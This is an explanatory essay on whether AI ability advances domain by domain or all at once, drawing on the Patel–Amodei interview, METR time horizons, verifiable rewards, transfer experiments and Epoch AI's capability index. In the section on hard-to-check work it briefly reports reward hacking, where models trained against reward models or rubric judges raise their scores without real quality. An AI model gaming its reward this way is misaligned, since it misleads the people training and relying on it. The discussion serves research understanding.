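# Does AI competence arrive domain by domain or all at once? The dispute and what it implies for automating software work

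## The two pictures of AI progress and how the dispute arose

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to take over most of the work of making software, but they disagree about how it will get there. On the domain-by-domain picture, AI becomes competent in some kinds of work well before others, so automation spreads gradually and comes late to work whose results are hard to check. On the threshold picture, people can hand over very little work until a system is generally reliable, after which many kinds of work become automatable within a short time. The disagreement affects forecasts because a model that writes excellent code is strong evidence of coming automation on the domain-by-domain picture but weaker evidence on the threshold picture, where code is only one of the things the model has to get right.

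### The exchange between Patel and Amodei

The disagreement surfaced on 13 February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. By this he means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any interface that people use for digital work.

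Amodei split his remaining doubt in two. He assigned about 5% to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The rest concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result quickly and easily, often with a program; the standard example is code that must pass tests. Amodei had almost no doubt about verifiable tasks, and he expected AI to handle coding from end to end within a year or two. Over a decade, his confidence about the two kinds of task therefore differed by only around five percentage points.

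Patel objected to there being a gap at all. He said people are good both at things that give them a checkable reward and at things that do not, so the emphasis on verification suggested to him that Amodei did not really believe the models generalize. Amodei answered that he was almost sure precisely because models do generalize, and were already carrying over a good deal from tasks that can be verified to tasks that cannot. This is usually called transfer, where training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it did not train on. Patel replied that people do not improve in this split way. Amodei said "It's not a binary thing" and that, if he turned out to be wrong, models would do all the verifiable things and many of the gains would carry over, but the models would never "fully color in the other side of the box".

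Patel then asked whether models could automate even software engineering if transfer is weak and they master only the verifiable domains. He was unsure, because parts of the job, such as writing long memos, have no test to pass. Amodei replied that writing memos about a grand vision is part of running a company. He granted that engineers do write design documents, but said the models could nearly do that already. He then listed the stages between AI writing most of the code and the world needing far fewer engineers.

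Patel doubts that a model with such a split in its abilities has general ability in the first place. He had raised a similar worry earlier in the interview when he paraphrased Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, as saying that a system with the true core of human learning would not need purpose-built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. These doubts support one half of the threshold picture, the claim that little gets automated without general ability. They leave open how quickly general ability would arrive, and nothing Patel said in the exchange commits him to a sudden jump.

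The other half, the abrupt change, has been part of the field's vocabulary for longer. Helen Toner (2026), who writes on AI policy, observes that one of the main uses of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is to predict a phase change, with things one way before AGI exists and another way after.

Patel has since shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of progress on verifiable work. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which models already excel, so models that are still narrow could speed it up enormously. Eleven days later,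 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still called OpenAI's GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, one that can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He added that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3, its predecessor from 2020. Patel therefore doesn't fit neatly into either picture, because he expects a fast and general change that starts from very uneven abilities.

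### How language models learn, and how researchers measure them

Both men were talking about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that computes what text is likely to follow the text it is given. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the values after each batch to improve later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scores can be objective, such as whether code passes its tests, or depend on judgment, such as people's ratings of the model's replies.

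Amodei bases his confidence in transfer on a comparison between these phases. OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first model in the series, on a narrow body of text (fan fiction, as he remembered it), and skill at predicting that text did not carry over well to other kinds. For GPT-2, the company gathered pages from links on Reddit, and broad abilities began to appear. Amodei told Patel that a model given a list of house sizes and prices would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression that it had never seen before. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it expands from mathematics competitions to code to many other tasks, with wide transfer once the range of tasks is wide enough. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the internet supplied broad text ready-made, whereas somebody has to build the tasks for reinforcement learning and find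 a way to score them.

Much of the evidence about software work concerns agents. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. To compare models or agents, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Amodei cited OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and recalled scores rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. It is hard to tell from such scores how much useful work a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) complain that benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks, that their makers often select problems that are hard for current models, and that models soon reach the top of the scale.

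At the evaluation group METR, they developed an alternative called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The team assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Each agent tried each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve of success against human working time and read off the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That length was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. In November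 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the model fails about half of its one-hour tasks. The figure is therefore a poor guide to reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds at a kind of task, rather than whether it can succeed at all. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead, the horizons were four to six times shorter. A program also scored every task in their set, so the best-known curve of AI progress at first covered only verifiable work.

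### Three questions inside "gradual or binary"

Asking whether progress is gradual or binary runs together three questions:

- Does the underlying ability grow smoothly over time?
- Do different domains advance together?
- Does usefulness rise in step with ability?

Computer chess shows that the answers can differ. Andy Jones, an AI researcher quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), points out that from 1985 chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. A human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. (These figures are rounded, since on the standard Elo formula a swing that size takes about 760 points, or some fifteen years at that pace.) Ability grew smoothly, but the likely winner changed within a small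 part of the period. Other domains did not advance with chess, so a program that could beat a grandmaster could not write a letter.

Amodei and Patel disagree less on the three questions than the word "binary" suggests. Amodei described ability as growing in "soft, smooth exponentials", and Patel did not argue for anything more abrupt. They are also close on usefulness. Amodei said that computer use "has to pass a point of reliability", which is a threshold claim about a single skill, and he thought this was one of the things holding back deployment. Patel gave an example of models being fairly good at a task without taking over any of the job. They do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of finding the best clips in a transcript, but he still hires people for it because he cannot coach a model over the months as he would an employee.

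That leaves the domains as the real point of difference. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. If two domains improve at the same speed but one started later, the gap in skill at any moment may be large while the delay stays short. The delay grows if one of them improves more slowly. The skill of today's models alone doesn't show which case applies. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, identifies the central question as how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over into work where success is harder to measure.

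### Where "jagged" and the time spectrum come from

Both ideas in the dispute, uneven ability and a graded scale in place of a threshold, date from 2023. The word "jagged" comes from an experiment with 758 management consultants, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper from September 2023. The researchers gave some consultants no AI, some GPT-4, and some GPT-4 with a brief lesson in prompting. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the results. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case, which required reconciling a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes, 84.5% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of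 those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the lesson. A model can thus be expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder, a pattern called a jagged profile. The experiment is good evidence of this unevenness, but it tested only one model at one time, so it can't show whether the gaps close.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the graded scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), replacing a binary threshold for general AI with a spectrum of task times. A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-second AGI recognizes objects in images, a one-hour AGI handles most tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-day AGI develops new apps, and a one-month AGI writes something as large as an operating system. Ngo ordered tasks by time mainly because staying coherent over a long stretch is hard. The longer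 a task runs, the further a model drifts from the situations in its training. Long tasks also take more computing power and more time to train on.

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea behind their time horizon, although his definition is far more demanding. His covers most cognitive work and requires the system to beat most experts, while theirs covers mainly software tasks and requires success half the time. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead grades systems separately on depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how many kinds of work they can do).

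Treating progress as a spectrum did not end the argument, which continued in the comments under Ngo's post. Ngo guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected the growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought that once systems were really good at all tasks of 2,000 seconds, about half an hour, they would quickly generalize to much longer ones and also speed up AI research itself. Another commenter doubted that tasks of equal length should be grouped together. The commenter's examples were summarizing a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each takes a person a month, but the commenter thought AI might manage the summary soon, while the research would stay out of reach of language models without new algorithms. Ngo conceded that AI would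 not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think.

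## Why training improves some kinds of work before others

Reinforcement learning requires scores, which are easy to produce for some kinds of work and nearly impossible for others. This is the main reason competence might arrive domain by domain, though how much it matters depends on how well skills learned in one domain transfer to others.

### How a checkable reward works

Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the smallest difference between any two numbers at least x places apart in a list. For the list 4, 9, 1, 7 and x = 2, the answer is 2, the difference between 9 and 7. The obvious method of comparing every pair is correct, but a list of 100,000 numbers has about five billion pairs, so the program runs out of time. A faster method keeps the earlier numbers in sorted order and uses binary search to find the one closest to the current number, halving the search range at every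 step.

The developers have ten tests for this problem, each with a known answer and a time limit. A round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 programs. Its output is partly random, so the programs differ.
2. A checking program runs each of them on the ten tests and awards the share passed. Say twelve programs use the slow method and score 0.6, while four use the fast one and score 1.
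3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average, 0.7, from every score. The fast programs end up at +0.3 and the slow ones at −0.1.
4. The algorithm shifts the weights, the adjustable values inside the network, so that the text of the above-average programs becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of recipe on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pre-trained. They ran 200 rounds, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. A person who spent one minute grading each attempt would need more than 13 working years.

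The number-list problem is one of theirs. Before reinforcement learning, the model's 16 attempts used three different strategies, and afterwards all 16 used binary search. The training covered only mathematics, so this is a small case of transfer.

The reward carries little information because a long program receives a single score, which doesn't show which lines were good or bad. The algorithm therefore needs many attempts to separate skill from luck. It also learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts get the same score, so a model that always fails gets no guidance. This is one reason it helps to give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

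Much of what this training adds is reliability. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised the success rate on a single attempt from 73% to 87%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the original model solved 97.8% and the trained one 96.6%, so the original could already solve nearly all the problems, just not consistently. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

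### Work that no program can score

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, writes that to practise a task, a model must be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. Choosing a research direction meets none of these conditions. A laboratory can't rerun the same two years with a different choice, each attempt is slow, and a project's failure doesn't prove that it was a bad choice. Writing a novel lacks only the automated reward. A model can produce any number of drafts, but no program can tell which is best, and good readers disagree.

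Developers usually fall back on human judgment. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. It can then score millions of new replies without further human work. But the main model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites earlier work showing that hard optimization against a learned reward model ends in reward hacking, where the score rises without the quality it is supposed to measure. Developers can add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but this also limits what the model can learn.

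A written rubric makes the standard more explicit. For a medical question, it might require that the answer name the likely cause, list the warning signs and mention when to see a doctor. Another language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that leaves out only the warning signs earns 0.7.

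In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges give undeserved credit. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The most common error was accepting an answer that did only one of two things a criterion asked for. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%.

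Using a stronger judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. After a model was trained with that judge, grading models that used the rubric preferred its new answers, while those that graded without the rubric preferred its earlier ones. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include. *Rubric Dropout* adds that specific criteria are hard to write for a whole dataset, so writers end up including generic ones.

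These faults slow progress on hard-to-check work, but they don't stop it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model on creative writing by comparing drafts in pairs and introducing the rubric's criteria in stages. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps without new human ratings or a stronger judge, and it won 70.5% of comparisons in a human evaluation. Writing exercises are much simpler than a novel, but they are just as hard for a program to mark.

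Software work varies in how easily it can be checked. Tests can establish that a program returns the right answer within a time limit. They are much less useful for judging whether another engineer will be able to change the program next year, or whether the team should have built it.

### Ease of checking as a forecast

If practice depends on scoring, then ease of scoring should predict which kinds of work AI masters first. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turns this into a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. By easy to verify he means that:

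- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the check closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. He also expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

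The important factor here is how hard the work is to check, which can be very different from how hard it is to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while a new diet can be proposed in moments but takes years to test. Wei also gives the example of Instagram, which took engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. This overstates what a layperson can check, since they can see that a photo uploads but not that the passwords are safe. A software project can therefore look verifiable when only part of it is.

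People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of tests for a coding problem. The order in which domains advance therefore depends partly on where companies find it worthwhile to build checkers.

Karpathy applies the same idea to jobs. He argues that the best predictor of what computers would automate in the 1980s was whether someone could write down the exact procedure, as with bookkeeping, and that the best predictor now is whether someone can check the result. He expects AI to improve rapidly at verifiable tasks, perhaps surpassing the top experts, and to lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that depend on context and common sense.

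Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of them were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so there are few failures on them to compare with the successes.

Mathematics offers a better comparison, because the same models work on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check problems within one field. In his November 2026 essay, Patel grants that AI has progressed disproportionately in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, and much less in devising new theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Wei predicted this pattern, but Patel emphasizes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours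 without needing that ability. A lag in hard-to-check work may matter less than it seems if enough of a field's work is checkable.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in Metz (2026), *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, that coding may be a poor guide to everything else because its feedback is so good. Another economist, Alex Imas, observes in the same article that "the valleys in the technology are closing". This could be because companies find each weakness and train on it, or because training on other things carries over. The first explanation fits the domain-by-domain view, while the second fits the threshold view, in which many domains improve together.

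### Amodei's analogy and Sutton's objection

Wei's rule covers only tasks that developers train on directly. Karpathy thinks ability at other tasks has to come from generalization, "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation. Amodei is much more confident in generalization because he saw broad abilities appear between GPT-1 and GPT-2 as the training text became more varied.

He told Patel that practice tasks for reinforcement learning have the same purpose as that text, which is to give the model enough variety to generalize rather than to cover every skill. If he is right, weak transfer from a few kinds of task is poor evidence about transfer from hundreds.

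Amodei's analogy with GPT-2 is weakest for work that is hard to check, which is where he most needs it. The web pages used to train GPT-2 contained stories, arguments and advice, so broadening the text added examples of hard-to-check work. Broadening a set of checkable tasks adds no such examples, so Amodei's argument depends on those tasks teaching the same skills, such as planning or noticing an error, that a novelist or a research director uses. They may well do so, but GPT-2 doesn't demonstrate it.

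Richard Sutton himself goes further than the objection about purpose-built environments that Patel drew from him. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said "We're not seeing transfer anywhere". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems it is given. Sutton argues that when several solutions fit, the procedure does not favour one that will also work on new problems, so researchers have to tinker until they happen on one. He also pointed out that training a network on something new often makes it worse at what it could already do.

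Patel offered Olympiad mathematics as a counterexample. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what language models were trained on, and that if only one method solves all the problems, finding it doesn't count as generalizing. These objections make his claim hard to test on finished models. Researchers can test it more easily by taking one model, adding training they fully control, and measuring what else changes.

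Patel had already made a version of the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, practising tasks in advance is pointless, and if they won't, general AI is not close. His example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could easily train a model to do this, but laboratories prepare their slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every such small task.

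One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to a company. Amodei replied that Patel had found a real puzzle, but one that probably doesn't matter. Models need far more practice than people, but the same was true of pre-training, which took trillions of words and still produced general abilities.

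The existence of purpose-built environments is weak evidence for or against transfer. Companies would have to build them if there were no transfer, but they would also build them if transfer were strong and direct practice still gave slightly better results.

### What the transfer experiments found

Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others before and after. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 existing models that did well at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other domains. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

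To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in both ways. When it was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. When it was trained with reinforcement learning instead, the score was 70.0%, and most other scores also rose.

Cheng and colleagues later used the same starting model and mathematics problems from Huan's project, and added a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

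| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
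| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Both Qwen models improved at coding and science, but their results differed on following instructions and inventing content. Huan's model learned much more mathematics than Cheng's, which may be why more of its improvement carried over to other work. Gemma learned little mathematics, and its scores fell on nine of the eleven tests outside mathematics and coding. One exception was a test of using software tools, where Gemma's score rose from 43.3% to 52.6% while that of Cheng's Qwen model fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

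Some of the apparent transfer is probably an artefact. Huan's team recorded a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, a test of planning, while Cheng's team recorded one from 54.3% to 66.1%. The trained models scored about the same, so most of the difference comes from how the two teams tested the original model. A model fresh from pre-training often fails to answer in the expected form, and almost any further training can fix that. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less room for this kind of improvement.

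Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses with a simplified mathematical model, in which a network first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. With a single training problem, their result for a new problem comes down to:

new odds of a strategy = old odds × (change in its odds on the training problem)^c

Here the odds compare one strategy with another, and c measures how much the two problems overlap in the network's internal representation. If practice multiplies a strategy's odds by 16 and c is 0.5, it multiplies the odds on the new problem by four. The score on the new problem rises if the strategy suits it and falls if it needs a different one. Habits therefore transfer automatically whenever problems overlap, but they don't always bring skill with them. This partly supports Sutton's point that nothing in the training procedure makes generalization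 good, but not his claim that transfer is nowhere to be seen.

Coding shows the same inconsistency. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that practice on mathematics helped models with puzzles but often made them worse at coding, whereas both Qwen models in the table got better at coding. When a model already followed instructions, practice on code improved its performance on most other tasks, but a model fresh from pre-training picked up rigid formatting habits that interfered with other tasks.

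Amodei's prediction concerns variety, and the evidence slightly supports it. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. This copy beat the mathematics-only copy on eight of the eleven tests outside both subjects, but was still worse than the original model on five. This was a single run, and two subjects are far fewer than Amodei has in mind.

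Almost all of these tests have answer keys, so they mostly measure transfer from one checkable task to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also studied open-ended conversation. They trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, one on mathematics with a program checking its answers and another on conversation with a reward model scoring its replies.

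The copy trained on mathematics rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on MATH500. It also rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a coding test, although its training included almost no programming. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares replies to open-ended requests, it rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, while the copy trained on conversation reached 61.2%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the mathematics copy rose from 26.5% to 64.2% and the conversation copy reached 79.4%. Training on checkable problems therefore produced about 45% of the gain from direct training on AlpacaEval and about 71% on Arena-Hard.

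More variety among checkable questions did little to close the gap. A copy trained on questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, reached 35.1% on AlpacaEval. An existing model trained on 46 times as many questions of that type reached 30.3%. This is the most direct evidence against Amodei's analogy, since training on a wider range of checkable questions brought hardly any extra improvement on tasks without checkable answers. However, the judge was a language model and may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Yin and colleagues found that a gap remained on Arena-Hard after they adjusted for length and formatting.

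Training on conversation also improved performance on checkable tasks. The conversation copy, which never saw a correct answer during training, scored 79.2% on MATH500 and 82.3% on HumanEval, almost level with the mathematics copy. Most of the gain on checkable tasks came within the first 1,000 prompts. A model can hardly learn that much mathematics from so little practice, so the training probably brought out abilities it already had from pre-training. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence on whether newly learned skills carry over.

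The experiments are evidence for weak transfer, in which practice on checkable work helps with other work, but much less than practising that other work directly. If transfer were strong, the copy trained on mathematics would have been nearly as good at conversation as the copy trained on conversation. The main reason for caution is the small scale of the experiments. The models have between 4 and 14 billion weights, and Yin and colleagues trained each copy in about three hours on a single machine, so the results can't rule out the change that Amodei expects from far broader training. The experiments also didn't test whether the models could choose a research direction or defend a software design, which METR's tests of judgment come closer to doing. If transfer stays weak in the largest models, their skill at design and planning will lag behind their skill at writing code that has tests until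 developers find better ways to score designs and plans.

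## How closely abilities in different domains rise together

Researchers can use years of test scores to see which abilities improved together in the largest models, which small training experiments can't show. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a single number per model predicts most of its scores. This seems to favour the threshold picture, in which many domains advance together, but one underlying ability can also bring different domains to competence years apart.

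### One number for many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into an index of general capability. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Every model gets an ability, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness. Epoch AI then calculates the expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

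A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula is easier to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. They equal the steepness multiplied by ability minus difficulty.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit the known scores. The search doesn't use data on the models' release dates or computing power. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap in which tests they took.

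How steeply a benchmark's score rises with ability depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them after a small gain in ability. If they range from easy to very hard, its score climbs slowly. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

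In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how well one number per model explains scores on different benchmarks. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures come from the same scores used to fit the formula, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

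Some of the remaining variation comes from specialization. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focused more on code and Google more on images. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can score low on the index while being very capable in its own field.

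The ability number also predicts results outside the index. It accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. Combining many tests therefore seems to capture something that individual tests measure less well.

It is less clear that a shared cause explains the pattern. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children because both increase with age, and a single number would predict both quite well. Similarly, later language models have more computing power, better data and more training in every subject. If a company improved coding and science by entirely separate means, the scores would still rise together. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. The index also covers only work that someone has turned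 into a benchmark, so it offers little evidence about whether models can choose a research direction or write a novel.

### How one ability can produce staggered domains

Suppose a software company cares about three kinds of work: writing code that passes tests, reviewing other people's code, and choosing what to build. Their difficulties are 0, 2 and 5. All three depend on a single ability, which starts at 0 and rises by 2 units a year. (These numbers are invented.) The success rate on each kind of work reaches 50% when ability equals difficulty, which happens immediately for writing tested code, after one year for review, and after two and a half years for choosing what to build.

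The steepness determines how long each change takes. Going from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, a gain of 4.4. This requires 4.4 units of ability, or 2.2 years, at steepness 1, and 1.1 units, or about seven months, at steepness 4.

| Work | Steepness | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested code | 1 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Code review | 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
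| Choosing what to build | 1 | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| Tested code | 4 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Code review | 4 | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Choosing what to build | 4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

At steepness 4, in year 2 the model is almost perfect at two kinds of work and almost useless at the third. A year later it is good at all three. One ability rose at a constant speed throughout, so an observer would be wrong to take the year 2 profile as proof that the model has no general ability, or the jump in year 3 as proof of a breakthrough.

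Both pictures can therefore include a general factor and still differ on how far apart the difficulties are relative to the speed of progress. With difficulties of 0, 0.5 and 1, all three kinds of work would reach 50% within six months of each other, much as the threshold picture predicts. Faster progress has the same effect. If ability rose by 8 units a year instead of 2, the original delay of two and a half years would shrink to seven and a half months. This is one way to make sense of Patel's current view.

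Real benchmarks differ in both respects. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the published index. At that rate, the best models would take two to three years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but a year or less on ARC-AGI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests where AI overtook human experts and found that AI usually went from well below the experts' level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39% in late 2023. Models passed the experts about a year later.

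If choosing what to build in the example depended instead on a separate ability that grew half as fast, AI would take five years to reach 50% at it, and each new level of difficulty would take twice as long as in the other domains. Researchers have to measure growth within each domain to tell a late start from slow growth.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the broadest attempt to compare progress across domains. METR used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people needed to complete the tasks and find scores for many leading models. It also analysed data on Tesla's self-driving software, using a different method. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its own tasks.

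| Kind of work | Horizon at 50% success | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, science questions, competition mathematics | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

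METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but ability levels differed enormously. Models could handle coding tasks that take people over an hour, yet failed at computer-use tasks that take people a few minutes. The creators of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a model can score poorly even when it understands the task. METR doubted that clicking errors explained the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read the structure of a page directly.

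A hundredfold difference in horizon is fewer than seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, computer use is a little over two years behind software. With a fortyfold difference, it is about 21 months behind. Both figures are close to METR's own estimate of about two years.

Self-driving improved more slowly. Software's horizon, with a doubling time of four months, becomes eight times longer in a year. Tesla's system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or a factor of 1.5, so it fell behind software by a further factor of five every year. Driving involves the physical world and much stricter safety demands, so it may be a poor guide to office work, but it shows that domains don't all automatically improve at the same speed.

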